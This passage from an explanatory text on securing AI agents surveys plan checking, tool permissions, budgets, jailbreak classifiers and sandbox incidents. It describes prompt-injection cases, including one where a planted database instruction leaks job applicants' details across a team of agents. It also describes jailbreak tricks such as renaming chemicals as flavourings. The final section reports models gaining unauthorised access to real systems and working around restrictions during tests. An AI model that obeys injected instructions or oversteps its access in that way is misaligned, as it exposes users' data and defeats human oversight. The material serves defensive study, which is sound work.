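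CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before the agent acts. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for rule violations. For example, a rule might forbid disconnecting a computer from a network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after taking other actions that are hard to undo. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and sends the privileged model the path that breaks the rule, so that the model can try to repair the plan. CaMeLoT treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

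The guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents, a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. They planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator put the summarised data into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats all requests as trusted, so it included the extra email in its plan. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

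Agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write branches in advance for whatever might appear, and the resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to these plans but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the plan's legitimate step for closing the notice opens the attacker's page. Policies help little because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning to check.

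Simplex tolerates any command from its unverified controller, but CaMeL depends on the model that writes the plan being trustworthy. If that model pursued a harmful goal of its own, only CaMeL's policy checks would limit the damage.

### Permissions, budgets and approvals

A simpler protection is to take tools away from an agent before it can misuse them. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof checker to work out when this is enough. Dongol compares the agent with an identical one that never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the other agent would not also reveal while doing the user's task.

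The main theorem shows that an agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injected instruction could use. The timing matters, as it does in Simplex. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and then loses its "send" tool, an instruction injected through the email can send the secret before the tool is removed. If the agent loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the instruction can still send anything private that was already in the agent's memory before the tool is removed.

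The theorem assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, and that the model follows these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a model whose timing of misbehaviour depends on a secret it has read. The agent also can no longer reply to an email after reading it. The definition of security doesn't penalise this kind of loss, so a monitor that blocked every call would count as perfectly secure.

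Requiring user approval lets an agent keep a tool, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If a user approves a reply and the approval covers the next use of the "send" tool, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data first. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the real reply. Approving the exact message prevents this. Even then, an attacker who can see when messages are sent may learn whether the private data match the approved reply, because a matching message would go out one step early.

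Willison warns that users who face constant approval requests may start saying yes to all of them. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels of checks to reduce the number of requests. The agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions, such as bank transfers, would require full checks and approval through more than one channel.

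A budget limits the damage even when every other check fails. If an agent can make at most $B$ payments a day of at most $L$ dollars each, and someone notices a problem within $D$ days, the loss is at most

$$B\times L\times D$$

If an agent can make five payments a day of up to \$200 each, and a failure takes three days to notice, the most it can lose in that time is \$3,000, whatever the model does. But if 10,000 customers use copies of the agent and one attack works on all of them, the total could reach \$30 million, so the operator also needs a limit across all copies.

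Designers can also make more actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or holding large payments for a day. The delay has to give people enough time to notice a problem and cancel the action.

### Constitutional Classifiers

None of these controls helps when the user is the attacker and the answer itself is harmful. Permission rules cannot distinguish a chemistry lesson from help with a chemical weapon, so developers use filters trained on examples to tell the two apart. They measure how well the filters work instead of proving it.

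In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples from them, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One classifier checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway.

In the first trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine described jailbreaks that got more than six answers. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, because a technique that gets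 answers to only some of the questions still reveals a weakness in the defence.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a more practical version of its classifiers reduced the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The paper also reports on a week-long public test in which 339 participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

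Later attackers hid requests in pieces of computer code, or had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. A filter that checks only the answer can miss such substitutions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the protected model's activations.

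A breach counted as high-risk if one technique got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the cost column, the older design is set at 100.

| Filter | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
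| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in running cost is much clearer than the gain in robustness. If the oldest and newest filters were equally easy to breach, the newest would have had about a 15% chance of being breached at most once in its smaller trial. The questions and rewards also changed between trials. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe.

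The probe helps partly because its errors correlate less with the larger classifier's than a second ordinary classifier's would. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers.

### A layered defence under repeated attack

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defence that needs no training. The first layer marks the user's text as data and restates the model's safety rules. In the second, the same model checks its answer in a separate conversation and withdraws it if it looks harmful. The researchers tried 300 harmful tasks on two small open models, first with one fixed prompt per task and then with an automated attacker that could make up to ten attempts.

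| Model | Defence | One fixed prompt succeeds | Attacker succeeds within ten attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The harmless test requests were designed to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Most of the attacker's gain on Qwen came from trying again. In a test on 100 tasks, an attacker that saw the model's replies succeeded on 48, while one that never saw them succeeded on 41.

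An earlier version applied the first layer only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A lightweight first stage can save computation, but later stages provide no protection against the attacks it misses.

### Where containment stops

Simplex works because the fallback can bring the machine back from the edge of the safe region. Software can similarly reverse a payment or restore a file, but it can't take back harmful information once a user has read or copied it. Even if a filter stops an answer halfway, the user has already seen the first half. Protection therefore depends on stopping the answer before the user sees it, which for now means relying on learned filters and the model's own refusals.

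The boundary may also be set up wrongly. During the first classifier trial, an error in the program around the classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a more serious case. Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

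Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports on a review of recent tests run in the company's own sandbox, an isolated environment for running models. The review found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found configuration errors that models had used, though none had compromised an outside system. Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The classifier can miss attempts, so the sandbox still has to be configured correctly.
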